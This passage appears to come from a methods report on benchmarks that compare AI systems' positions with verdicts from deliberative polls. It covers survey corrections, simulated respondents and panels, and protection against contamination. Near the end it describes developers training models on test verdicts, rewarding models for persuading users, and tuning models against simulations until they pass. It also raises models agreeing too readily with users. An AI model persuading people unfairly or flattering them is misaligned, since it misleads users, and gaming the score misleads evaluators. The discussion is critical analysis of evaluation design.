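A survey whose answers have a correlation of 0.9 with the deliberative verdicts would cut the number of deliberations needed by four fifths, but one with a correlation of 0.5 is hardly worth correcting. If a survey with a correlation of 0.3 is given a weight of 1, the estimate is worse than one based on the verdicts alone.

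The correlation that matters is between the two versions of the score being averaged, one based on the survey and the other on deliberation. In the example with 40 issues, suppose deliberation reversed the survey majority on six, so that the AI lost five agreements and gained one. The survey would still match the deliberative majority on 34 of the 40 issues, but the correlation between the AI's two sets of scores would be only 0.57. Each deliberated issue would then be worth about 1.5 issues deliberated without the survey, and the margin of error would narrow from 13 points to 11. Scoring the distance between the AI's rating and the public's average may give a higher correlation, because a change in support from 51% to 49% would then change the score only slightly instead of reversing it.

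The survey doesn't have to cover the whole list. With 12 deliberated issues and a correlation of 0.9, surveying 120 issues makes each deliberated issue worth 3.7 without a survey, and surveying 400 makes it worth 4.7, as long as the builder also draws the surveyed issues at random. Each question doesn't need many respondents either. If perfectly precise survey results would vary by 18 points from issue to issue and correlate at 0.9 with the verdicts, collecting only 200 answers per issue would reduce the correlation to about 0.88. An ordinary polling firm could therefore cover 400 issues by asking 2,000 people 40 questions each.

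### Twelve issues say little about how good the survey is

All these gains depend on r. A builder can estimate r only from issues that have both a survey result and a verdict, and few benchmarks will have many such issues. The ranges below are 95% intervals for an observed correlation of 0.7.

| Deliberated issues | True r could be | Each issue could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
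| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

With 12 issues, the survey could be nearly useless or make the deliberations almost six times as valuable. Results for proposals on the same topic tend to be correlated, so 65 proposals in 12 topics would give a range closer to that for 30 issues than for 100.

With few verdicts, the weighted formula can also do worse than a plain average of them, because the builder has to estimate the weight from the same verdicts. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, the formula beats the plain average only if r is greater than 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of verdicts. With 12 verdicts the threshold is 0.32, and the interval for r in the table extends below it.

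They also found that using the same verdicts to choose the weight and to calculate the margin tends to make the margin too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the verdicts in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. With only 12 verdicts, however, splitting them raises the threshold to 0.5.

Choosing the weight before the deliberations avoids both difficulties. The builder could estimate it from past deliberative polls that also have survey results, or use a moderate value such as 0.7. A weight fixed in advance may make the result less precise than it could be, but it can't bias it. If the builder does estimate the weight from the new verdicts, *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting it to between 0 and 1 in small samples, which at least prevents absurd values.

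### Why a good average leaves individual issues open

A corrected average doesn't show how a deliberating group would decide any single issue, and the survey can predict that only with a wide margin of error. Suppose verdicts have a standard deviation of 20 points across issues and a correlation of 0.9 with the survey results. The best prediction of a single verdict then has a typical error of 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or 8.7 points. If the corrected survey predicts 55% support, the chance that a deliberating group would reject the proposal is about 28%.

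| Predicted support | Chance the verdict is below 50%, r = 0.7 | Chance the verdict is below 50%, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 36% | 28% |
| 60% | 24% | 13% |
| 65% | 15% | 4% |
| 70% | 8% | 1% |

These figures are slightly optimistic, since they assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the builder knows the correction exactly.

A benchmark builder can use the table to decide which issues to answer from the survey. To keep the chance of naming the wrong majority below 5% on each issue, the builder would answer only those with predicted support above 64% or below 36% if the correlation is 0.9, and above 73% or below 27% if it is 0.7. When verdicts average 50% support, 43% of issues meet this standard at a correlation of 0.9, but only 9% do at 0.7. On a list of 2,000 issues, that is about 850 at 0.9 and fewer than 200 at 0.7. Most of these will be proposals that nearly everyone likes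 or dislikes, so the contested issues would still need deliberation.

Averages for parts of the list can be wrong even when the overall average is right. Suppose surveys overstate considered support by 10 points on policy questions and understate it by 6 on family questions. If the builder deliberates on equal numbers of each and calculates one pooled correction, that correction is −2. Corrected support is then 8 points too high on policy and 8 too low on family, so a comparison between the two is wrong by 16 points. Mozer proves that deliberating on more issues doesn't reduce this kind of error. Calculating a separate correction for each domain does reduce it, but twelve issues spread over four domains leave only three for estimating each correction.

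Domains with more variable gaps should get more of the deliberations. If gaps vary by 15 points on family questions and by 5 on policy questions, and the two domains are equally large, the best split is three family issues for every policy issue. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, although Fienberg and Tanur (1995) point out in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had the idea first.

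An evaluator may care less about an AI's average gap from the public than about its largest gaps. Deng and colleagues extend the correction to measures of the largest gaps, such as the average over the worst tenth of cases. This would suit a benchmark with hundreds of verdicts, but with only 12, the worst tenth is a single issue.

### Estimating informed opinion from a survey alone

Political scientists have an older way to estimate what an informed public would think that requires no deliberation. *Uninformed votes* (1996), by Larry Bartels, applied it to U.S. presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels compared well-informed and poorly informed voters with similar characteristics and used the differences to estimate how everyone would have voted if fully informed. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, voters' actual choices differed considerably from these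 estimates, so the cues and shortcuts people rely on were a poor substitute for knowledge.

The method needs a survey that includes some factual questions. With invented numbers for two equally large age groups, it works like this:

| | Well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the others | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 45 and over | 50% | 40% | 30% | 35% |

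Support across the whole survey is 40%. Among well-informed respondents alone it is 47%, but two thirds of them are 45 or over. The method instead assigns each age group the level of support among its well-informed members, which gives (60% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 50%. Real applications use a regression with many characteristics, such as education, income, race and party.

Scott Althaus and others applied the approach to opinions on policy. They found that differences in knowledge can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were well informed.

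The method assumes that a poorly informed 30-year-old who learned more would come to think like a well-informed 30-year-old with the same background. But people who follow politics may have different values from people who don't, and a regression can only adjust for characteristics that the survey recorded. Deliberation also involves more than learning facts.

*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) tested the approach against deliberative polling by applying both to the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates. In both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but much of the effect cancelled out because people moved in different directions. The net change was modest on most issues but substantial on a significant minority.

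This is the best available evidence that a cheap survey can approximate the results of deliberation, but broad similarity isn't enough to settle an issue where support is near 50%. The method also suits only some issues. Knowledge of politics is a reasonable measure of how informed someone is about policy questions, but it is hard to think of a quiz that would identify the people best informed about whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad.

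It is still worth adding the factual questions, because they cost little, and using the estimate of informed opinion as a second proxy. Comparing both proxies with real deliberative verdicts can then show whether the estimate correlates better with them than the raw survey does. The average gap between proxy and verdict can be used to correct the remaining error.

### How far deliberation moves opinion

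Studies of deliberation most consistently find that it brings political opponents closer together. In the polls behind their benchmark, Hewitt and colleagues found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. They cite earlier research in which opponents moved closer on complex policy questions but not on issues where people's views mainly express their identity.

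When the gap between the parties narrows, the overall average can rise or fall. If Democrats start at 7 and Republicans at 4, the gap can shrink by 0.31 because Democrats come down or because Republicans go up. With two equally large parties, the overall average would fall by about 0.16 in the first case and rise by the same amount in the second.

Predicting which way deliberation will shift opinion on a new topic is much harder than predicting the verdict. Suppose survey results have a standard deviation of 18 points across issues, and deliberation adds unpredictable shifts with a standard deviation of 9 points. The correlation between survey and verdict would still be 0.89, because popular proposals mostly stay popular. A method whose predictions correlate with verdicts at 0.9 may therefore not predict any of deliberation's effect. A fair test would compare its accuracy with that of assuming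 opinion won't change.

No published study appears to have predicted shifts on a new topic and then held a deliberation to check them. The closest evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who found a significant association between the effects of ten-minute AI conversations and the shifts in earlier polls. The association did not appear in a control group that chatted about travel. The conversations required no deliberative data on the topic, so a builder could in principle run them on new issues and use the answers people give afterward as a proxy for deliberative verdicts.

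I would be reluctant to do so for this purpose. A significant association can still be far too weak to predict individual shifts. The conversations also did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, which is the best-established effect of deliberation. Above all, the standard for judging AI systems would then depend on what AI systems had told people.

### Hand-picked issues

Choosing the deliberated issues by hand undermines the correction even if the choice seems balanced. In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani needed to keep a representative part of the 1921 census and discard the rest. Fienberg and Tanur recount that Gini and Galvani selected 29 of 214 districts so that the averages on seven characteristics matched the country's, but the selected districts differed substantially from Italy as a whole on other characteristics. Neyman used the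 case in 1934 to argue for random selection, and showed that selecting many small units was better than selecting a few large ones.

A builder who picks 12 topics to match the list on survey support and subject matter could make the same mistake. The topics also need to match the list on the gap between survey and verdict, which nobody knows until the group has deliberated. Organisers tend to favour complicated issues on which learning might change minds. If support falls by 10 points on those issues and by 3 on the rest, the builder will subtract 10 points from every survey result on the list when the right correction is close to 3.

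More sophisticated statistics can't fix this. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of the correction on housing prices. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every version was biased, and so was the plain average of the known prices.

An evaluator can look for signs of an unrepresentative draw by comparing the deliberated issues with the rest of the list. Mozer recommends checking whether the cheaper measurement, here survey support, has the same distribution in both. If survey support is between 40% and 60% on ten of the 12 deliberated issues but on only a third of the list, the draw was either not random or very unlucky. A close match is less informative, as the Italian census shows.

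### Testing on topics already used

A correction can look far more accurate than it is when the test issues resemble the ones used to fit it. The benchmark of Hewitt and colleagues, for example, has proposals on both onshore and offshore wind power, and three proposals to introduce ranked-choice voting that differ only in whether they concern local, state or congressional elections. Anyone who knows the shifts on two of the voting proposals can predict the shift on the third almost perfectly without understanding anything about deliberation.

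If a builder holds out the verdicts on 13 of the 65 proposals at random, nearly all of those proposals will closely resemble some of the other 52. To test a method on new topics, the builder has to hold out whole topics, for example by fitting the method on eleven topics, predicting the twelfth, and repeating this until each topic has been predicted once. A stricter test holds out a whole poll at a time, because topics in the same poll share participants, organisers and a date. If accuracy is much lower in the test by topic than in the random test, that is a clear sign that the random test's result came from the similarity between the held-out proposals and those used to fit the method.

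Estimating the average gap requires the same care. If a builder used the deliberated issues to train a model that improves the survey's predictions, then measured the remaining gap on those same issues, the gap would look too small because the model had already adapted to those verdicts. Song and colleagues found that reusing data in this way produced margins of error that were too narrow and missed the true value more often than they should. Training on some topics and measuring the gap on others avoids the problem, but leaves fewer topics for each task.

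### Survey answers that AI wrote or shaped

Online respondents can ask a chatbot what it thinks of a question, or have it fill in the whole questionnaire. Suppose 40% of people support a proposal, AI-written answers support it 90% of the time, and AI writes 15% of all answers. The survey will show 47.5% support. It will also exaggerate how well AI systems match public opinion, because AI wrote some of the answers counted as the public's.

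AI can shift answers that people write themselves, too. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, each person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 differed before and after the conversation by an average of 0.94 points for national policy questions and 1.30 for questions about chatbots. Some of that difference arises because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The six models had very similar effects, so different chatbots' effects on a survey would probably add up instead of cancelling out.

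If the same contaminated survey covers every issue and the builder draws the deliberated issues at random, AI-written answers wouldn't bias the overall score. The average gap between the survey results and the deliberative verdicts includes the bias from those answers, so the correction removes it. AI-written answers would still lower the correlation between the two, and with it the value of each deliberated issue.

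The protection fails when contamination differs between the deliberated issues and the rest. This would happen if the deliberated issues were surveyed in person and the others through an online panel. It would also happen if the builder applied an old gap to a new survey. Suppose deliberation used to lower support by 10 points, but consulting chatbots has already lowered it by 4 before the new survey. Subtracting the full 10 would overshoot by 4. A builder should therefore run the survey shortly before the deliberations and use the same method for every issue.

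The builder can check for contamination by interviewing a few hundred people in person on 20 or 30 of the issues and comparing their answers with the online ones. If an AI's agreement with surveys keeps rising over several years while its agreement with deliberative verdicts stays the same, AI may be influencing the survey answers.

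## Using AI models to predict deliberative verdicts

Some researchers now openly use AI models to generate survey answers instead of surveying people. This differs from respondents secretly submitting AI-written answers, which spoils a survey. Researchers are drawn to the method because it costs less, since a model can answer all 2,000 questions on an issue list in an afternoon.

A builder could use a model to predict how people would answer a survey, to play every member of an imaginary panel that deliberates, or to talk to real people one at a time in place of the group they would otherwise meet. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so each use needs its own evidence.

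### Predicting survey answers

The most direct approach is to train a model on past survey results. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, SubPOP, from 3,362 questions. Each of its roughly 70,000 records shows how one group of Americans, such as Southerners or college graduates, answered one question. They trained four open models to reproduce the percentage of each group choosing each answer, then tested them on questions not used in training, some from a different polling organisation.

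Error here means how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the real one. On about 500 unseen questions, spreading the answers evenly over all the options gave an error of 0.178. Describing the group to the best of the four models and asking it to answer gave 0.138, and training reduced this to 0.094. The lowest error to expect is 0.031, because two samples of real people from the same group differ by about that much through chance. The model therefore closed 57% of the gap between the even spread and this limit with training, and 27% without it. Training also reduced error for groups that were missing from the training data.

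More data would improve the predictions only slowly. A quarter of the dataset produced around three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error to 0.07. They recommend using such models to test a questionnaire before the real survey, not to replace the respondents.

Prediction accuracy depends on the question and the group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. When prompted 20 times to answer as one member of a group, the model often gave the same answer every time. When asked once for the percentage of the group giving each answer,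 it came closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases, but its predicted average still missed the real one by about 15% of the answer scale. The errors were larger for people far from the political centre, especially conservatives, and appeared to be smaller on abortion.

A statistical model could predict some of this error from the question, the group and the wording of the prompt. It explained about half of the variation in overall error, but only about a quarter of the variation in how far the average was off. A builder could use such a model to find the issues where predictions are likely to be worst and survey real people on those. However, Gong and colleagues tested only one AI model, and its training data may have included results from the survey it was predicting.

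Tests from 2026 suggest that these weaknesses persist. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) found that "digital twins", or AI copies of individual people, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith reports that the artificial respondents also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within about two points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, their estimates were off by up to 12.8 points, and bigger models didn't help. They published the test with Verasight, a polling firm that has an interest in the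 result, but their findings agree with Pew's.

That pattern is a problem for a benchmark, because its builder would most want predictions on the questions where models have the least evidence to draw on. Pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, but hardly anyone has polled the public on whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad, and a good issue list contains many questions of the second sort.

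The table shows how prediction error affects a proxy's value. It assumes that real survey results vary by 18 points from issue to issue and correlate at 0.9 with deliberative verdicts, and that the model's errors are random.

| Typical error in predicting the survey | Correlation with verdicts | Worth of each deliberated issue |
|---|---|---|
| None (a real survey) | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 5 points | 0.87 | 4.0 |
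| 10 points | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| 20 points | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 30 points | 0.46 | 1.3 |

Replacing the survey with a model whose typical error is 10 points halves the value of every deliberation. It would also save little money, because surveys cost far less per issue than deliberation. A builder doesn't need predictions to fill out the list either, since surveying 400 randomly drawn issues already makes each of 12 deliberated issues worth 4.7.

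A model that predicted survey answers perfectly would still be predicting opinion before deliberation. SubPOP and the data used by Gong and colleagues consist entirely of ordinary survey answers. A model that had predicted the first London survey exactly would have put support for a referendum on leaving the European Union at 60%, but support after deliberation was 45%. To predict that result, a model would also need to predict how deliberation changes people's opinions.

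### Simulating a deliberation among artificial citizens

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether a simulated panel can predict a real panel's verdict, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They checked whether artificial citizens start with the public's opinions, whether they influence one another, and whether they end up with the same opinions as a real panel.

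One study created 640 artificial Koreans, each with an age, sex, education, region and life story. Six AI models each simulated the whole population's answers to eight policy questions from two national surveys. The share choosing each answer differed from the real survey result by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, nearly every artificial citizen preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents.

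The artificial citizens also failed to reproduce the disagreements between demographic groups. In 110 comparisons between two groups, GPT-6-sol correctly identified the more supportive group 49 times and reversed the two 51 times, which is no better than chance. Giving the model each person's basic demographics reduced the average error from 41 points to 30, but adding a life story didn't reduce it further. GPT-6-sol was no more accurate than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

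In Jang and colleagues' simulated deliberations, most of the movement between positions didn't depend on speakers hearing one another. The researchers put the artificial citizens into groups of six, with three on each side, and had them speak in turn for three rounds. Speakers replied to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% of them changed position. The researchers then ran the same groups again, but let each speaker see only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the final split differed from that of the first run by an average of less than half a person per group.

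Jang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added one line to the instructions reminding each speaker of its starting position. The share of speakers who changed sides fell in every model, and with GPT-6-sol it fell from about half to almost none. Discussions in which nobody changed sides scored as well as the others on most measures of quality, so a builder can't judge whether a simulation is good by how impressive its transcript is.

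The last test used a real deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues created 498 artificial panellists, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the first survey. They had each one read a summary of both sides' cases and ran the discussions in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming among those who chose a side.

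| | At the start | After reading the arguments | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The real panel ended with 59% for resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. GPT-4.1-mini's majority was thin enough to count as a tie, but the other five were clear. The simulations were also far less accurate than a simple forecast that the panel wouldn't change its mind. That forecast would have been 57.0%, which is 2.2 points off, while the closest simulation was off by 10.

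These percentages exclude undecided people, which hides most of the deliberation's effect. The share of the real panel reserving judgment fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the artificial panellists could reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

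Jang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models were repeating something they had read about the case. When asked directly, all six correctly stated that the real panel had recommended resuming, but their simulated panels reached the opposite conclusion. Giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the real result. Telling each simulated panellist how its real counterpart had answered the first survey helped. Five of the six panels then favoured resuming, but mainly because the panellists took the side they had been given. All six were still further from the real panel's verdict than the first survey was.

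Another experiment suggests a cause. The researchers showed panellists the same opposing argument but varied who it was attributed to. Between 10% and 57% switched sides, depending on the model, when the argument was attributed to another participant, compared with 81% to 93% when it was presented as the panellist's own earlier statement. A simulation in which speakers mostly follow their own earlier statements leaves out participants' influence on one another, which is the part of deliberation a builder is paying for.

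The study reports several limits. The simulated sessions had no moderators and no experts to question, so they were much simpler than the real three-day events. The artificial panellists had only five personal characteristics, and the deliberations covered three areas of policy in one country. The models also ran with their reasoning turned off, and several were small, cheap versions. A stronger model with time to reason might do better, though it would have to improve a great deal to beat the forecast of no change.

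### Predicted shifts in an American poll

Even if a model gets people's starting opinions wrong, it might predict how far and in which direction deliberation would move them. A builder could then add the predicted shift to the results of a real survey. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites encouraging earlier research in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But such experiments usually involve a short text or a change of wording, and a weekend of deliberation is a much bigger intervention.

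Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, directly tested whether models could predict how opinions shift in deliberation, using the 2019 America in One Room poll. They had GPT-5.1 answer 72 of the poll's questions as 526 of the participants, based on their demographic details, then gave it a balanced briefing and asked the questions again. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 20 of the questions as the same 526 people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered 20 questions as 100 people. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile, by 0.50 points. The answers from Gemini, Claude and Llama shifted in the right direction but five to seven times as far as the real participants' answers, and DeepSeek's barely changed.

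GPT-5.1 did somewhat better on policy questions, which matter more to most benchmarks. It moved in the opposite direction from the real participants on 12 of 47 questions (26%). Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so its answers seem to contain some information about direction. But the error rate is still far too high for a benchmark builder who wants to record a verdict on each question.

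Wali and Tayyab also replaced the policy briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the effect of the real event, so political information can't have caused the shift. Builders who simulate opinion change should run this kind of check, because otherwise a shift caused by the format of the prompt can look like a response to the arguments.

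Wali and Tayyab suggest first holding a small real poll on the same subject. If a model consistently predicts shifts six times too large, the builder can divide them by six, and if it moves the wrong way on questions about political identity, the builder shouldn't use it. This is sensible, but it requires the kind of event the simulation was supposed to replace. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the real participants talked to one another and questioned experts, while the simulated ones mostly just read. When Wali and Tayyab added a discussion between agents, GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way less often on questions about the other party, but Gemini's shifts grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift.

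### Finding arguments before a real event

Jang and colleagues still think simulated deliberation is useful for finding arguments. Their artificial citizens each gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first contribution and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and about three quarters of them gave reasons for both sides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) likewise describes simulated debates as an inexpensive way to explore arguments before involving real people.

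A benchmark builder could use a model-generated list of arguments when preparing a briefing. In Snohomish County, for example, such a list might have helped the organisers anticipate that members would raise the environmental effects of data centres. It makes sense for people to write the briefing first and then check it against the list for omissions, because a first draft written by a model would also determine what the discussion is about.

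How well this works is unknown. Jang and colleagues had data on people's opinions but not on their arguments, so they couldn't test whether the simulated reasons covered those real citizens would raise. Organisers of past deliberative polls could run that test by comparing a model's list of reasons with transcripts of the small-group discussions. An incomplete list would do much less harm than a wrongly predicted verdict, since participants can still bring up whatever the list missed.

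### Letting people talk to a model in place of a group

In *DeliberationBench*, real people discuss questions with an AI model instead of with other people. Hewitt and colleagues designed it to evaluate AI systems, but the results also bear on whether conversations with a model could substitute for a deliberative poll.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned each of them one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals in their topic before and after a conversation with their model. Three quarters discussed the topic, while the rest talked about travel, which showed how much opinions would change without discussing policy. The researchers asked participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and gave the model almost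 no instructions. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average.

For each of the 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average change after these conversations with the shift in an earlier deliberative poll. The two were positively associated for the proposals on US policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed. There was no sign of an association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the content of the conversations seems to explain the association.

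The spread of people's ratings, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. It rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although this rise wasn't clearly larger than the travel group's (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations, rising by 0.03. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with their users too readily, whereas a stranger with opposing views would have pushed back, but they didn't test this explanation.

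They also found no significant differences between the six models overall, but this is limited evidence that the models are similar, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two models would have to differ by more than about 0.6 points on a proposal for the difference to be statistically significant, and many shifts in real polls are smaller than that.

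The main result is reassuring about influence, but it doesn't justify using the conversations in place of a poll, partly because the association is too weak. Each set contains around 30 proposals. If those proposals were independent, p-values of 0.01 or 0.02 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4, which reduces the typical error in predicting a shift by less than a tenth. The true correlation could be higher, because both sets of shifts contain random noise. It could also differ because proposals within a topic are related.

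Conversations with a model can also shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation but lead to a different verdict. Suppose a proposal starts with an average rating of 5.2. Deliberation lowers it to 4.6, while conversations with a model lower it to 5.1. Both ratings fall, so the case counts towards a positive association, even though the deliberators end up opposed and the model's users end up in favour.

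How people change their minds matters too. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move users in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. A deliberative poll has authority because its procedure includes balanced briefings, competing experts and people who disagree. Ten minutes with a chatbot includes none of these, so the result wouldn't have the same authority even if the average opinion matched the poll's.

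### When AI fills in the standard for AI

All three uses share a more basic problem. A deliberative benchmark is valuable largely because organisers can keep AI out of its judgments. If a model supplies the missing verdicts, the evaluator is comparing one AI system with another and presenting the second system's verdicts as the public's.

Suppose a developer's chatbot favours a set of proposals by 8 points more than a deliberating public would, and the benchmark's builder predicts the public's verdicts with a related model that favours them by 6 points more. The chatbot would then appear to lean by only 2 points, while a competitor's system that matched the public exactly would appear to lean 6 points the other way. Whichever system most resembled the predictor would score best.

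Using a model from a different company only partly reduces this problem, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared daily predictions by nine model set-ups with polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points, and internet access didn't consistently help. Averaging their predictions would have produced a precise-looking figure with the same bias. The six simulated Shin-Kori panels, which used models from four American and Chinese companies, also all erred in the same direction.

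Repeating a prediction doesn't help either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by the marketing researcher Steffen Jahn and colleagues that generated 21 artificial samples over three weeks. The samples came to match one another well, but they didn't match human answers equally well.

This objection applies less to a predictor trained on human answers, as in SubPOP, than to a chatbot asked what the public thinks. The predictor's errors should depend more on the survey data and less on the developer's choices. But it still starts from a general language model, and no comparable dataset of deliberative verdicts exists to train it on. *DeliberationBench* has 65 proposals, about 2% of the number of questions in SubPOP.

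### How far real verdicts can correct the predictions

Real verdicts on randomly drawn issues can correct a model's predictions just as they correct a survey, which is a good reply to the charge of circularity. The correction removes the average error whatever its cause, including any bias the predictor shares with the system under test. AI then supplies only a first estimate, and people's verdicts determine how much to change it.

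The reply works for averages if there are enough verdicts. If the error varies by 10 points from issue to issue, twelve independent verdicts estimate the average error to within about 6 points, so a shared bias of 6 points could easily go unnoticed. Fifty verdicts would narrow the margin to about 3 points.

As with surveys, subtracting the average error doesn't correct individual answers. If the predictor is 20 points too high on the 30% of issues that concern technology companies, and right on everything else, subtracting the average error of 6 points still leaves it 14 points too high on those issues. They are also the issues where a developer's own interests are most likely to affect its AI.

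Testing a predictor on published verdicts can make it look more accurate than it is, because the model may have read them. All six models in the Korean study could state the outcome of the Shin-Kori poll. That knowledge didn't improve the simulations, but it could easily improve a direct prediction. If a predictor misses published verdicts by 2 points and new ones by 9, a builder who measured the error on published polls would subtract 2 points instead of 9. A fair test therefore uses deliberations with unpublished results. The builder should record the predictions before the deliberation begins, and apply the correction only to the version of the model that made them.

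Pollsters at the Pew Research Center accept that AI may in time imitate people's answers more closely, but write that "a core philosophical point of polling" is to ask real people. Asking real people matters even more for a benchmark presented as having public authority. Someone who loses an argument in a citizens' assembly can see that other citizens heard both sides and disagreed. A forecast that they would have disagreed gives that person much less reason to accept the result, even if the forecast is right.

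### Why developers shouldn't train models to match the benchmark

A developer whose AI scores badly can raise the score by training the AI on the verdicts. Hewitt and colleagues say their benchmark isn't meant as a training target. One reason to avoid this is that the score would no longer be a good guide to the AI's agreement with the public on issues without verdicts. Suppose an AI agrees with considered public opinion on 75% of 2,000 issues, and its developer trains it on the 65 that have verdicts. If agreement on those 65 rises to 98% and agreement on the rest stays the same, the published score will be 98%, but agreement across all 2,000 will be about 76%.

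Training a model to score well on a check of influence would probably do more harm. The score depends on how far users' opinions move, so the model would be rewarded for moving people by an amount set by the deliberation. In effect, the developer would be training it to persuade. A misleading statistic that raised support from 4.0 to 5.5 would earn the same reward as a fair explanation with the same effect. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that a perfect correlation with the polls isn't the most desirable result. They treat no correlation, or a negative one, as a warning to investigate, and they want evaluators to check separately whether a model leaves users with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

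One of their plans could make this kind of training easier. Nobody can run an experiment with thousands of people for every new model, so they intend to develop simulated users, check them against human data, and recruit real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would save a lot of money, but a developer could privately run the same sort of simulation and adjust a model until it passed. And if the simulation missed the harm a model does, that model would never be tested with real people.

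Testing a random share of models on real people, regardless of their simulation results, would provide some protection. If the simulation misses half of all harmful models and evaluators also test a random fifth of the models that pass, the share caught rises from 50% to 60%, assuming the human study detects every harmful model tested. The gain is modest, but developers would also know that passing the simulation might not be enough.

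Developers could still reasonably train models on deliberative verdicts, as Anthropic has already done with principles that members of the public wrote. Training and test verdicts have to come from different topics, as they do when a builder tests a survey correction. An independent body should keep the test verdicts private until it has recorded the AI's answers. Once published, the verdicts are likely to end up in later models' training data, even if no developer intends it.

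## Deciding how often to repeat the deliberation

Private test verdicts stay out of training, but they can still become outdated, so the builder has to decide when to pay for another deliberation on the same question.

### Why verdicts go out of date

Four kinds of change can invalidate a comparison between an AI system and a verdict, but only three of them call for another deliberation.

| What changed | Example | What the builder should do |
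|---|---|---|
| The facts | A new law alters the case for an immigration policy | Update the briefing and deliberate again |
| The public's values | People come to care more about privacy than convenience | Deliberate again |
| The technology | AI agents now act for users, where chatbots only answered them | Write a new question and deliberate on it |
| The AI's behaviour | A new model argues harder for one side | Test the new model against the existing verdicts |

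Testing a new model's positions against old verdicts is cheap, but testing its influence is not, because evaluators have to recruit people to talk to it. Hewitt and colleagues needed 4,088 people to test six models. A builder who spends the whole budget on deliberation will have no money left to test the influence of the next models.

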